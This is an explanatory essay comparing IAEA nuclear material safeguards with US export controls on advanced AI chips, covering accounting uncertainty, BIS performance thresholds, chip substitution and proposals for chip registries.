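# Why advanced AI chips are harder to control than nuclear materials, and how they might be traced

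## What does controlling nuclear materials involve, and why are AI chips compared with them?

Uranium and plutonium can fuel power stations, and certain forms can be used in nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states holding these materials for peaceful purposes do not turn them into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Each state keeps accounts of its materials and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors verify the accounts using measurements, seals, cameras and visits.

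An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence requires, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies need thousands of these chips to train a leading AI model. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers have evaded the requirement. Several writers have proposed that governments control the chips much as they control enriched uranium, with declarations, records and inspections. Critics reply that chips and uranium differ too much for this to work. The two sides disagree partly about chips and partly about what nuclear controls achieve in practice. Those controls are less exact than their reputation suggests.

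### Why the material is the hard part

A fissile material is one whose atoms will split when a neutron of any energy hits them, even a slow one. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples. The number after each name is the total of protons and neutrons in the atom's nucleus, and atoms of the same element with different totals are called isotopes.

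Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Making bomb material from uranium therefore requires raising the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment. This is hard because the two isotopes are the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Modern plants separate them using the difference in their weight, which is a little over 1 per cent. They spin a uranium gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators link many together.

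Governments worry about plants that make ordinary reactor fuel because a state with a stock of fuel-grade uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To make fuel that is about 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove some 825 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 175. To reach 90 per cent, a level suited to weapons, it has to remove only about 167 more. (This ignores losses along the way.) Operators can also rearrange the centrifuges that make fuel so that they make bomb material, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

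A second route uses plutonium, which forms inside a working reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But used fuel is intensely radioactive, so the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

Designing and assembling a bomb is simple by comparison. Baker gives this as a main reason the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium, since whoever controls the material controls the step that most would-be weapon makers cannot manage. He adds that both materials are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

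### What states declare and what inspectors do

The legal basis for most of this work is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Every other member promises never to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

The five weapon states offer only selected facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks only on particular materials and sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So even the most developed inspection system in arms control does not cover the weapon states' military stocks.

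A member without nuclear weapons first declares the location, purpose and layout of its nuclear facilities. The basic agreement does not require it to declare uranium mines and mills. Full safeguards start once material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Over half of these states have also adopted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that covers mines and gives inspectors wider access. Governments drew it up after Iraq came close to a bomb by using secret sites.

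To account for its material, the operator divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. It keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments, production and losses for each zone. Commonly once a year, it halts or slows work to take a physical inventory, measuring the material actually present. The state passes the operator's reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the ledger against the material in the plant.

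Much of the checking is simple. Baker describes inspectors who count items, measure them with a tape and tip cans to feel whether they weigh what they should. An operator might cheat more subtly, by taking a little material from many cans or replacing a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) with a dummy. To detect this, inspectors use precise scales and radiation detectors, and they send samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with the floor plan the state supplied, in case someone has added a room or a pipe.

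Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating every measurement at each visit. An inspector measures a container, closes it with a seal that shows any tampering, and leaves a camera running. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recordings show nobody opening the container, inspectors can still rely on the earlier measurement. The agency gives its seals identifying features that make them harder to counterfeit, because someone who could copy a seal could open the container and reseal it with the copy. It also tracks fuel assemblies by serial number.

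The IAEA announces most of its inspections in advance. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the standard agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' notice of some routine inspections and a week's notice of the others. Advance notice helps cheats use concealment methods such as one listed in the IAEA's glossary, borrowing nuclear material from another plant while inspectors are in the building. The agency's countermeasures include short-notice and random inspections and, at enrichment plants, a limited number of unannounced ones. All of its verification work cost about $150 million in 2022, according to Baker, a modest sum for a system that reaches nearly every country.

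### How much is enough for a bomb?

Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material that, in the IAEA's judgement, could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The agency pairs it with an estimate of how long a prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
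| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The figures for enriched uranium refer to the uranium-235 it contains. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent.

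Inspectors use these times to decide how often to visit, returning roughly every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. They aim to notice a loss before anyone could finish a weapon. Some critics think the visits are too far apart, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than the machines the agency had in mind when it set the intervals.

The IAEA's significant quantity is a planning threshold that sets the size of loss inspectors look for. It is often mistaken for the least material a bomb-maker needs, a reading that *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects. The agency's definition already allows for material lost in manufacture. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, enough in theory for about 2,600 weapons, according to the Center for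 Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). That is about 3 kg per weapon. The IAEA's unit is 8 kg, so the same eight tonnes come to only 1,000 significant quantities.

### Why the books do not balance

The central figure in nuclear accounting is material unaccounted for, the gap between what the books say a plant holds and what measurement finds there:

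material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a zone starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its records should show 110 kg at the end of the year. If staff measure 109.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in a filter, or it may never have existed because a scale read too high earlier in the year.

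How alarming the gap is depends on the form of the material. The IAEA separates items from bulk material. An item is a unit that staff can identify individually, such as a fuel assembly or a sealed drum. Bulk material is loose liquid, gas, powder, or small pellets that aren't individually identified. If a zone holds only items, the gap should be zero, and any other result points to a problem that someone must investigate. If a plant handles bulk material, the agency expects a gap because powder clings to pipes, solution stays in tanks, and each measurement has some error. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaign group's figures on the country's plutonium in 2004, also treats some mismatch as inevitable wherever plants process large amounts.

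At a big plant the error is large in absolute terms. For plutonium reprocessing the IAEA gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent in closing the balance. Take a plant the size of Rokkasho, with 8,000 kg of plutonium passing through in a year:

1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg, and 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant from which no material has been diverted will still show a gap of more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about one year out of three.

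The annual balance at such a plant is close to useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of material. If the agency accepts one false alarm in every twenty years when nothing is taken, it must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations. The theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, about 234 kg would have to disappear, or 29 significant quantities. Baker reports that 90 per cent is the IAEA's own standard for detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites.

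Closing the books more often helps, up to a point. In a month the same plant would handle about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is under 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. A sudden theft of 8 kg would at least be larger than the typical error. A patient thief, though, would take less than a kilogram a month, and over the year the monthly errors accumulate. If they are independent of one another they add up to about 23 kg. If one badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, the total is back at 80 kg. (A real plant also has to estimate what is inside its pipes each time, so these figures flatter it.)

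In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plants handling plutonium in bulk. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* attributes this to both technical and political obstacles. Miller's paper is more than three decades old, and the 1 per cent figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. It would have to do much better, though, because even an uncertainty of a quarter of a per cent on 8,000 kg is 20 kg.

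A thief taking 8 kg of plutonium from Rokkasho would still have to get it past cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which are there partly because the agency knows that accounting is not enough on its own. But nuclear accounting has never tracked the location of every gram. Expecting chip tracking to locate every chip would hold it to a stricter standard than governments apply to plutonium safeguards.

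### The chip, the server and the licence

An AI chip is a piece of silicon packaged with fast memory. Much of the writing on chip control uses the H100 as the standard example, a chip released in 2022 by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips. The chip sits on a board, a printed circuit that supplies power and connections. One or more boards go into a server, a complete computer that commonly holds eight H100s. Racks of servers fill a data centre, a building with the electricity and cooling to run thousands of chips as one machine. Buyers can get AI chips singly, on boards or inside finished servers, so a rule that covered only loose chips would miss many of them.

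The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sets the US rules. It keeps a list of goods that need permission to be exported from the US or re-exported from another country, and each entry has a code. In October 2022 it added two codes for AI hardware. 3A090, in the electronics category, covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, in the computers category, covers computers, boards and other assemblies that contain such chips.

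A chip falls under 3A090 because of its performance, whatever its brand or price. The first version of the rule looked partly at how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, and Nvidia responded with slower-linked models for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to a score for processing power:

score = operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers processed

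The main threshold was 4,800, and a lower one applied to chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area of silicon. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of nearly 16,000.

A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a licence, which covers particular goods, a particular recipient and a particular use. The restricted destinations were at first China and Macau, and the 2023 revision added several dozen other countries. Three kinds of transaction can require a licence. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, because it moves between two foreign countries. If the Malaysian buyer then hands it to another Malaysian firm, US law treats the change of user as an in-country transfer, even if the server never leaves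 the building. The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States, because the foreign factory used American technology to make them.

Both systems are meant to detect diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that nobody authorised. Nuclear safeguards are based on agreements that states have signed, while chip controls are based on American law. The IAEA also tracks stocks as well as movements, so a plant must be able to show what it holds today even if nothing has moved for a year. An export licence, on its own, covers only a movement. Most proposals to control chips like nuclear material amount to adding a continuous record of where the chips are.

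### The case for the comparison

Writers on AI policy have borrowed both the term and the idea of non-proliferation. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the term typically refers to chips in AI governance, and export controls are the standard example. The paper also applies it to trained models, algorithms and data.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the comparison most boldly in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they call for governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They note that governments have controlled weapons of mass destruction by restricting critical inputs, such as fissile material for nuclear weapons and precursor chemicals for chemical ones. They regard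 chips as the equivalent input for AI, for three reasons. Chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make. They are physical objects, so officials can locate them and stop them at a border, whereas an algorithm can be emailed. And the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

For this last point they cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its results on standard tests. This is good evidence that models with more computing power behind them tend to score higher, but it does not show how few chips a dangerous system would need. Anyone designing a control system has to set that number, as the IAEA did when it chose 8 kg.

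The proposed controls on chips borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards. Sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and buyers with good records could skip the licence if they reported every resale and relocation. More enforcement officers would visit data centres and compare the chips with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use would confirm that the chips were still there. Officials would watch worn-out chips being scrapped, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a chip, unlike uranium, can run software that reports its location, and could shut down if its permission to operate lapsed.

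They want to keep chips from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which is a narrower aim than the comparison with uranium might suggest. They rely on mutual threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers. They also say that the software measures will not give perfect security and are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver. A system with those aims can work despite some leakage, but one meant to deny China a large computing cluster would need to be much tighter.

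A more measured argument, and one that does not depend on uranium at all, appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It credits computing power with four properties that make it a handle for governments:

- It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that draw a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable: someone who controls a physical chip can keep others from using it, which is much harder with data or a trained model.
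- It is quantifiable, since one can measure and report an amount of computing power.
- Its supply is concentrated, with a small number of companies dominating several of the key steps in production.

These properties closely match those that nuclear inspectors rely on, but detectability applies to the data centre and excludability to the chip. A site that uses as much electricity as a town is easy to notice even without a satellite, but a satellite can't help find a crate of chips in a warehouse. An argument that works for a large cluster may therefore fail for individual chips, which smugglers move by the crate.

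Baker draws on the history of arms control to assess whether states could verify a treaty on AI, considering only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips. He finds that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable obstacles (secrecy, cost and missing legal powers) could fall to levels that states have managed before with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop ways of inspecting a chip without exposing its owner's data, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand later, as happened when strong nuclear inspection regimes grew out of weak ones.

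### The case against it

The fullest rejection of the comparison is a guest essay in AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (summer 2025). It argues that three differences between AI and nuclear technology are fatal to the wider idea of an "IAEA for AI", which the heads of several AI companies have suggested.

One difference is that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of nuclear fission is still the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses will probably be commercial, and even armies will use much of it for purposes other than weapons, such as logistics and decision support.

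Another is the lack of an input that governments can withhold. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest to such an input, but advanced ones have reached China despite tight controls. Chinese firms may also learn to make their own in time, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Trained models are software, which anyone can copy without limit.

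The remaining difference is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI systems vary in how useful they are.

This last objection weakens the analogy most. The significant quantity makes sense because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium to explode. A company with half as many chips, however, can train a smaller model or take longer to train the same one. A regulator can still set a threshold, but it would not be based on a physical limit, and it may have to change as algorithms improve. Hendrycks and colleagues obscure this difference when they liken computing power to a bomb's yield.

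The argument about inputs is weaker than it looks. The essay contrasts chips with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but nuclear safeguards do not focus mainly on raw uranium. The basic agreement excludes mines, and plutonium exists in nature only in traces. The ability to enrich and reprocess is scarcer. Few have this industrial skill, but others can learn it, so it resembles chip-making more closely than the essay suggests. Smuggling does not settle whether chips are harder to control, because nuclear controls have leaked too. The answer depends on how much gets through and whether that is enough to matter.

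The essay's argument about models is stronger. Once someone publishes a capable model, keeping track of chips can't undo the release, though a user still needs some hardware to run it. This limits what even perfect chip control could achieve, but it doesn't settle whether governments can keep count of the chips. The essay recommends standards bodies and sector regulators modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of nuclear-style control, but a government could adopt that advice and still want to know where its exported chips had gone.

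In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman is more concerned with who would control chip tracking than with whether it would work. If American officials, or companies acting for them, could locate and disable chips anywhere in the world, the United States would gain a degree of power that other countries might refuse to accept.

People who believe chips cannot be controlled like nuclear materials also make a more practical argument with three premises. They say, first, that AI chips are fungible, meaning one unit can replace another, so an inspector cannot rely on a count. Second, factories make chips by the million, while the IAEA monitors a limited number of nuclear facilities. Third, chips have many civilian uses. The chip that trains a weapons model can equally well serve a hospital, a bank or a film studio, so finding one does not prove what its owner is doing.

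## Are advanced chips interchangeable, and does that defeat accounting?

People who call chips fungible may mean either of two things. One is that any H100 can do the work of any other, just as one lot of natural uranium can replace another of the same specification. A company could then sell a hundred H100s and still pass a simple count by borrowing a hundred for the inspection. The other is that a buyer who can't get an H100 can use several weaker chips instead. If so, a government could keep perfect records of every H100 and still miss computing power built from chips it doesn't track.

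### How the American score works

The BIS score, trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, is officially called total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definition. The basic step in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS counts this step as two operations, as chip makers do in their datasheets.

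Chips calculate faster with short numbers than with long ones, but less precisely. Multiplying speed by bit length puts both kinds of calculation on one scale. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score.

The exporter must also ignore sparsity, a shortcut that saves time by skipping zeros. Manufacturers tend to advertise the faster speed with sparsity included. NVIDIA lists its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would give a score of 31,664. Without sparsity, the speed halves and the score is about 15,830.

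Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, a table compiled from manufacturers' datasheets, puts the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, manages 148 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. So:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

15,824 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7

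On this measure a buyer needs seven H20s to match one H100.

The H20's score is no accident. BIS combines total processing performance with a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. For data-centre chips the two work together like this:

| Total processing performance | Performance density at which BIS lists the chip |
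| --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | Never |

BIS added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). The H20 scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. At that score, it avoids restriction under the density test only if its silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, so the rule favours a large chip that runs well below its potential. The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, with 41 per cent fewer cores.

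The density test makes pooling harder but doesn't prevent it. A chip that scores 1,599 doesn't have to be listed, no matter how small it is, and ten of them total 15,990, slightly more than an H100's score.

### What seven H20s can and cannot do

The score measures only arithmetic. A chip also needs memory to hold the model, a fast connection between memory and processor, links to other chips, and electricity.

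| | One H100 | One H20 | Seven H20s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total processing performance | 15,824 | 2,368 | 16,576 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 672 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 28 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 400 W | 2,800 W |

Seven H20s draw four times as much power as the one H100 they replace. Together they also have more than eight times its memory capacity and bandwidth, which matter more than arithmetic speed for some jobs.

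Running a chatbot is one of those jobs. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip reads essentially the whole model from memory. An H100 can read a 70 GB model about 48 times a second, and an H20 about 57 times. So for a single user, one H20 produces text nearly a fifth faster than one H100.

The H20's advantage disappears as the number of users grows. A chip can read the model once to serve all users at the same time, but each extra user adds arithmetic. If the model uses 16-bit numbers, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and an H100 at about 295. The H20 stays ahead until there are about 44 users, and with several hundred the H100 produces 6.7 times as much text. These figures are upper limits calculated from the datasheets, and they leave out the memory that each conversation takes up. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference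 Chips*, a blog post by Architects' Tech Alliance, also rates the H20 highly for this kind of work, but its figures are theoretical too.

Training a large model is harder with H20s because training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. To match 1,000 H100s on the score, a company would need nearly 6,700 H20s. At eight chips to a server, that means about 840 servers instead of 125, and the chips alone would draw 2.7 megawatts instead of 0.7.

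The links inside each server would be fast enough, since Nvidia left them at full speed after BIS dropped its link-speed test in 2023. But nearly seven times as many chips would have to share the work and keep exchanging results across the slower network between servers, so the cluster would probably need more than 6,700 H20s. A rich company or a state could still build it, at a much greater cost.

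So the number of H20s equivalent to one H100 depends on the use. It is almost seven for training a model, but less than one for running a chatbot for a handful of people.

### Old servers and gaming cards

When Chinese buyers could not get the chips they wanted, they turned to older ones. In 2026 the United States tightened its enforcement against smuggling, and Chinese customs reportedly held up even chips that had export approval. The price of servers built around the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose to as much as 600,000 yuan, triple the price at the end of 2025, according to the Financial Times as relayed by Telepolis.pl's *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* also reports a tripling, and gives a top price of $82,000.

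By late September, sellers were asking about twice that. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, a weekly review from a price-reporting company, lists complete servers with the 80 GB A100 at 1.15 million to 1.35 million yuan. These are asking prices, not confirmed sales, and the lower figure from earlier in the year may be for servers with less memory. Rising memory prices probably also account for part of the increase.

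The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it takes about 3.2 of them to match an H100. Renters value the A100 more highly than its score implies. In the same September review, an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta rented for 82,500 yuan a month and an A100 server for 37,500, a ratio of 2.2. The H100's memory is about 1.7 times as fast as the A100's, so the rent ratio falls between the memory ratio and the score ratio of 3.2, roughly as one would expect if some customers need arithmetic and others need memory. Another notice from Shanghai Metals Market describes steady demand for the A100 for running models and for small and medium-sized training jobs.

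Buyers have turned to gaming hardware too. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 in the Yangtze River Delta drops 5.17%* reports that in October 2026 two dealers offered the same batch of 100 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards, from 700,000 yuan per server. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to 130,000, according to the Financial Times.

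American rules are looser for gaming cards. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is not listed at all if it scores below 4,800. But gaming cards are awkward substitutes for data-centre chips, because they have less memory and lack the fast direct links. The older RTX 4090, for example, has 24 GB, so a 70 GB model would have to be spread over at least three cards. Prices reflect these limits, with sellers asking at least 60 per cent more for a server of six-year-old A100s than for one full of new RTX 5090s.

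All of these chips can be used for serious work. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that a laboratory could in theory train a leading model on older chips, though it would cost more and take longer. Substitution makes chip controls less effective, but it is still an added expense, as the price of an old A100 shows.

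### Why the line keeps moving

Uranium-235 never becomes more potent, so the IAEA can leave its threshold at 25 kg, but chips keep improving. CNAS estimates that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so a chip that scores 2,400 today may have a successor at the same price that scores 4,800 two years later. BIS must therefore either keep its threshold and license more and more ordinary products, or raise it and stop controlling chips that it recently thought dangerous.

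Computer export controls had this problem long before AI. In December 2015 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, agreed to raise its performance threshold for computers. The United States followed with a rule, which is available on vLex.

Regulators sometimes have to change how they measure computing performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a formula that overweighted arithmetic on short numbers with one based on 64-bit arithmetic. But AI mostly uses short numbers, so the 2006 formula would give a very low score to the H20, a chip that runs chatbots well. The H20 does only 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while the H200 does at least 34 trillion.

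The revisions have come faster for AI chips. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to rewrite tests it had introduced only a year earlier. It changed the rules again in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters still need a licence to send listed chips to China, but BIS no longer presumes refusal for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. It now considers those applications case by case, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions.

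The H200 qualifies comfortably, with a score of about 15,830 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI300X scores 20,912, just under the limit, which is more than four times the score of 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence. By including memory speed, BIS also acknowledged that a chip's usefulness depends on more than arithmetic.

Changing the threshold makes record-keeping somewhat harder but doesn't prevent it, because a registry can keep a chip's entry after the chip drops below the threshold. Accounting can't settle the harder question of whether the threshold is set at the right level.

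### How the uranium trade handles identical atoms

Interchangeability need not defeat accounting, since nuclear accounting works even though uranium is more interchangeable than chips. Traders can swap equal amounts of the same grade, and processing plants mix uranium from different sources. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a guide from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a Japanese power company that buys Australian uranium and has it converted into a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. At several of these plants it mixes with uranium from elsewhere, and after that nobody can tell which atoms came from Australia.

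Australia sells its uranium on the condition, called an obligation, that it stays in peaceful use. Nobody can track individual atoms, so the obligation applies to an amount of uranium.

Equivalence applies when material loses its identity through mixing. If a plant mixes 100 tonnes of Australian uranium with 300 tonnes from other countries, the operator must treat 100 tonnes of the mixture as Australian, no matter which 100 tonnes. The operator may not use lower-quality material to make up that amount.

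Proportionality applies when a plant or reactor then changes the mixture. A quarter of the uranium in this example was Australian, so if a plant enriches it, a quarter of the enriched uranium carries the Australian obligation. If a reactor burns the resulting fuel, a quarter of the plutonium that forms also carries the obligation.

Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same banknotes. Commercial plants likewise mix their customers' batches and allocate the output by bookkeeping, according to the World Nuclear Association (2015), the industry's trade body.

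Owners can even exchange obligations while the uranium stays where it is, and UK government guidance provides for this. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* records that alarmed critics include Friends of the Earth Sydney, which told a Senate inquiry that actual atoms of Australian uranium could and did enter the French and British weapons programmes. That could be true without anyone breaking the rules, so long as an equal amount stayed under safeguards. Only the amount matters to a bomb-maker, but accounting by amount still leaves a gap, because a country that runs its power stations on imported uranium can save its own for weapons.

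The system also depends on sellers insisting on it. IAEA safeguards do not distinguish uranium by origin, which leaves suppliers to track obligations themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that Kazakhstan and some African producers did not track their exports carefully, which put commercial pressure on stricter sellers to relax their own demands in India.

### Counting chips one by one

Accounting for chips is much simpler. Each H100 remains a separate object, whereas nuclear material in solution mixes together and can leave residue in pipes. In the IAEA's terms, chips are items, like fuel assemblies, so the records should match the count exactly. If a data centre's records list 8,000 H100s and inspectors find 7,999, one chip is missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

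Individual identifiers also let inspectors detect borrowed chips. CNAS proposes that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and that inspectors match the identifier on each chip they examine to its entry. The neighbour's hundred H100s would pass a simple count, but their identifiers would be registered to someone else. This works even though identical chips do the same work, as long as nobody can forge an identifier, which is an engineering problem.

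Mixed stocks of chips need to be counted by total computing power, much as nuclear material is counted by amount. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100. On the BIS score, an A100 is worth about 0.32 of an H100, so a site with 500 H100s and 1,000 A100s has about 815 H100-equivalents.

BIS already uses totals like this. In January 2025 it announced caps on the combined score of the chips that many countries could install, but it never enforced them. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the caps to wartime rationing. BIS's January 2026 rule limits the combined score of each chip model exported to China to half of what US customers have received. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send listed chips to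 any data centre that they know will give Chinese-owned companies, among others, access to a combined score of more than 12 million. That is about 758 H100s or 2,404 A100s.

The fungibility argument is strongest for chips below the control threshold. The IAEA counts low-grade uranium as well as high-grade, so a state cannot avoid accounting by stockpiling weaker material, but chip controls have no equivalent for weaker chips. BIS could lower its threshold to cover chips that score 1,599, but it would then be regulating many more everyday products, and every reduction would leave some weaker chip just below the new threshold.

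Users of listed chips can still stay under a combined limit by dividing their work among clusters. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report a warning from several members of their expert group. If a user could split a job across about ten clusters, they said, a monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth the size of the job it was meant to catch. A tenth of the 12 million limit would be about 76 H100s, or ten servers, which many ordinary businesses rent. The November rule is meant to prevent this by counting data centres that share work as one, but officials first have to discover the sharing.

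Accounting for chips also has the same gap as accounting for imported uranium. A Chinese company that obtains H200s under licence for its commercial work can reassign its older chips to work that BIS would never have licensed, while every chip stays at its registered address.

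## How many chips are made, and where can they be counted?

A registry can reveal that a chip is missing only if someone has registered it. The factory is the natural place to register chips, because one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. But a factory's records show only the first customer for each chip, and the chip can change hands many times after that.

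### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print with it. It delivers only a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, so governments could keep a complete list. The list would show which factories can make advanced chips, but not how many AI chips they make, since the same machines print processors for phones.

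The most important of these factories belong to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the design files to TSMC, which prints the circuits on wafers. Wafers are thin discs of silicon, typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A saw then cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. The largest die a lithography machine can print measures about 850 square millimetres, and about 60 of that size fit on a wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, each contain two such dies, so one wafer makes at most about 30 chips.

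Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called packaging, to produce the finished chip.

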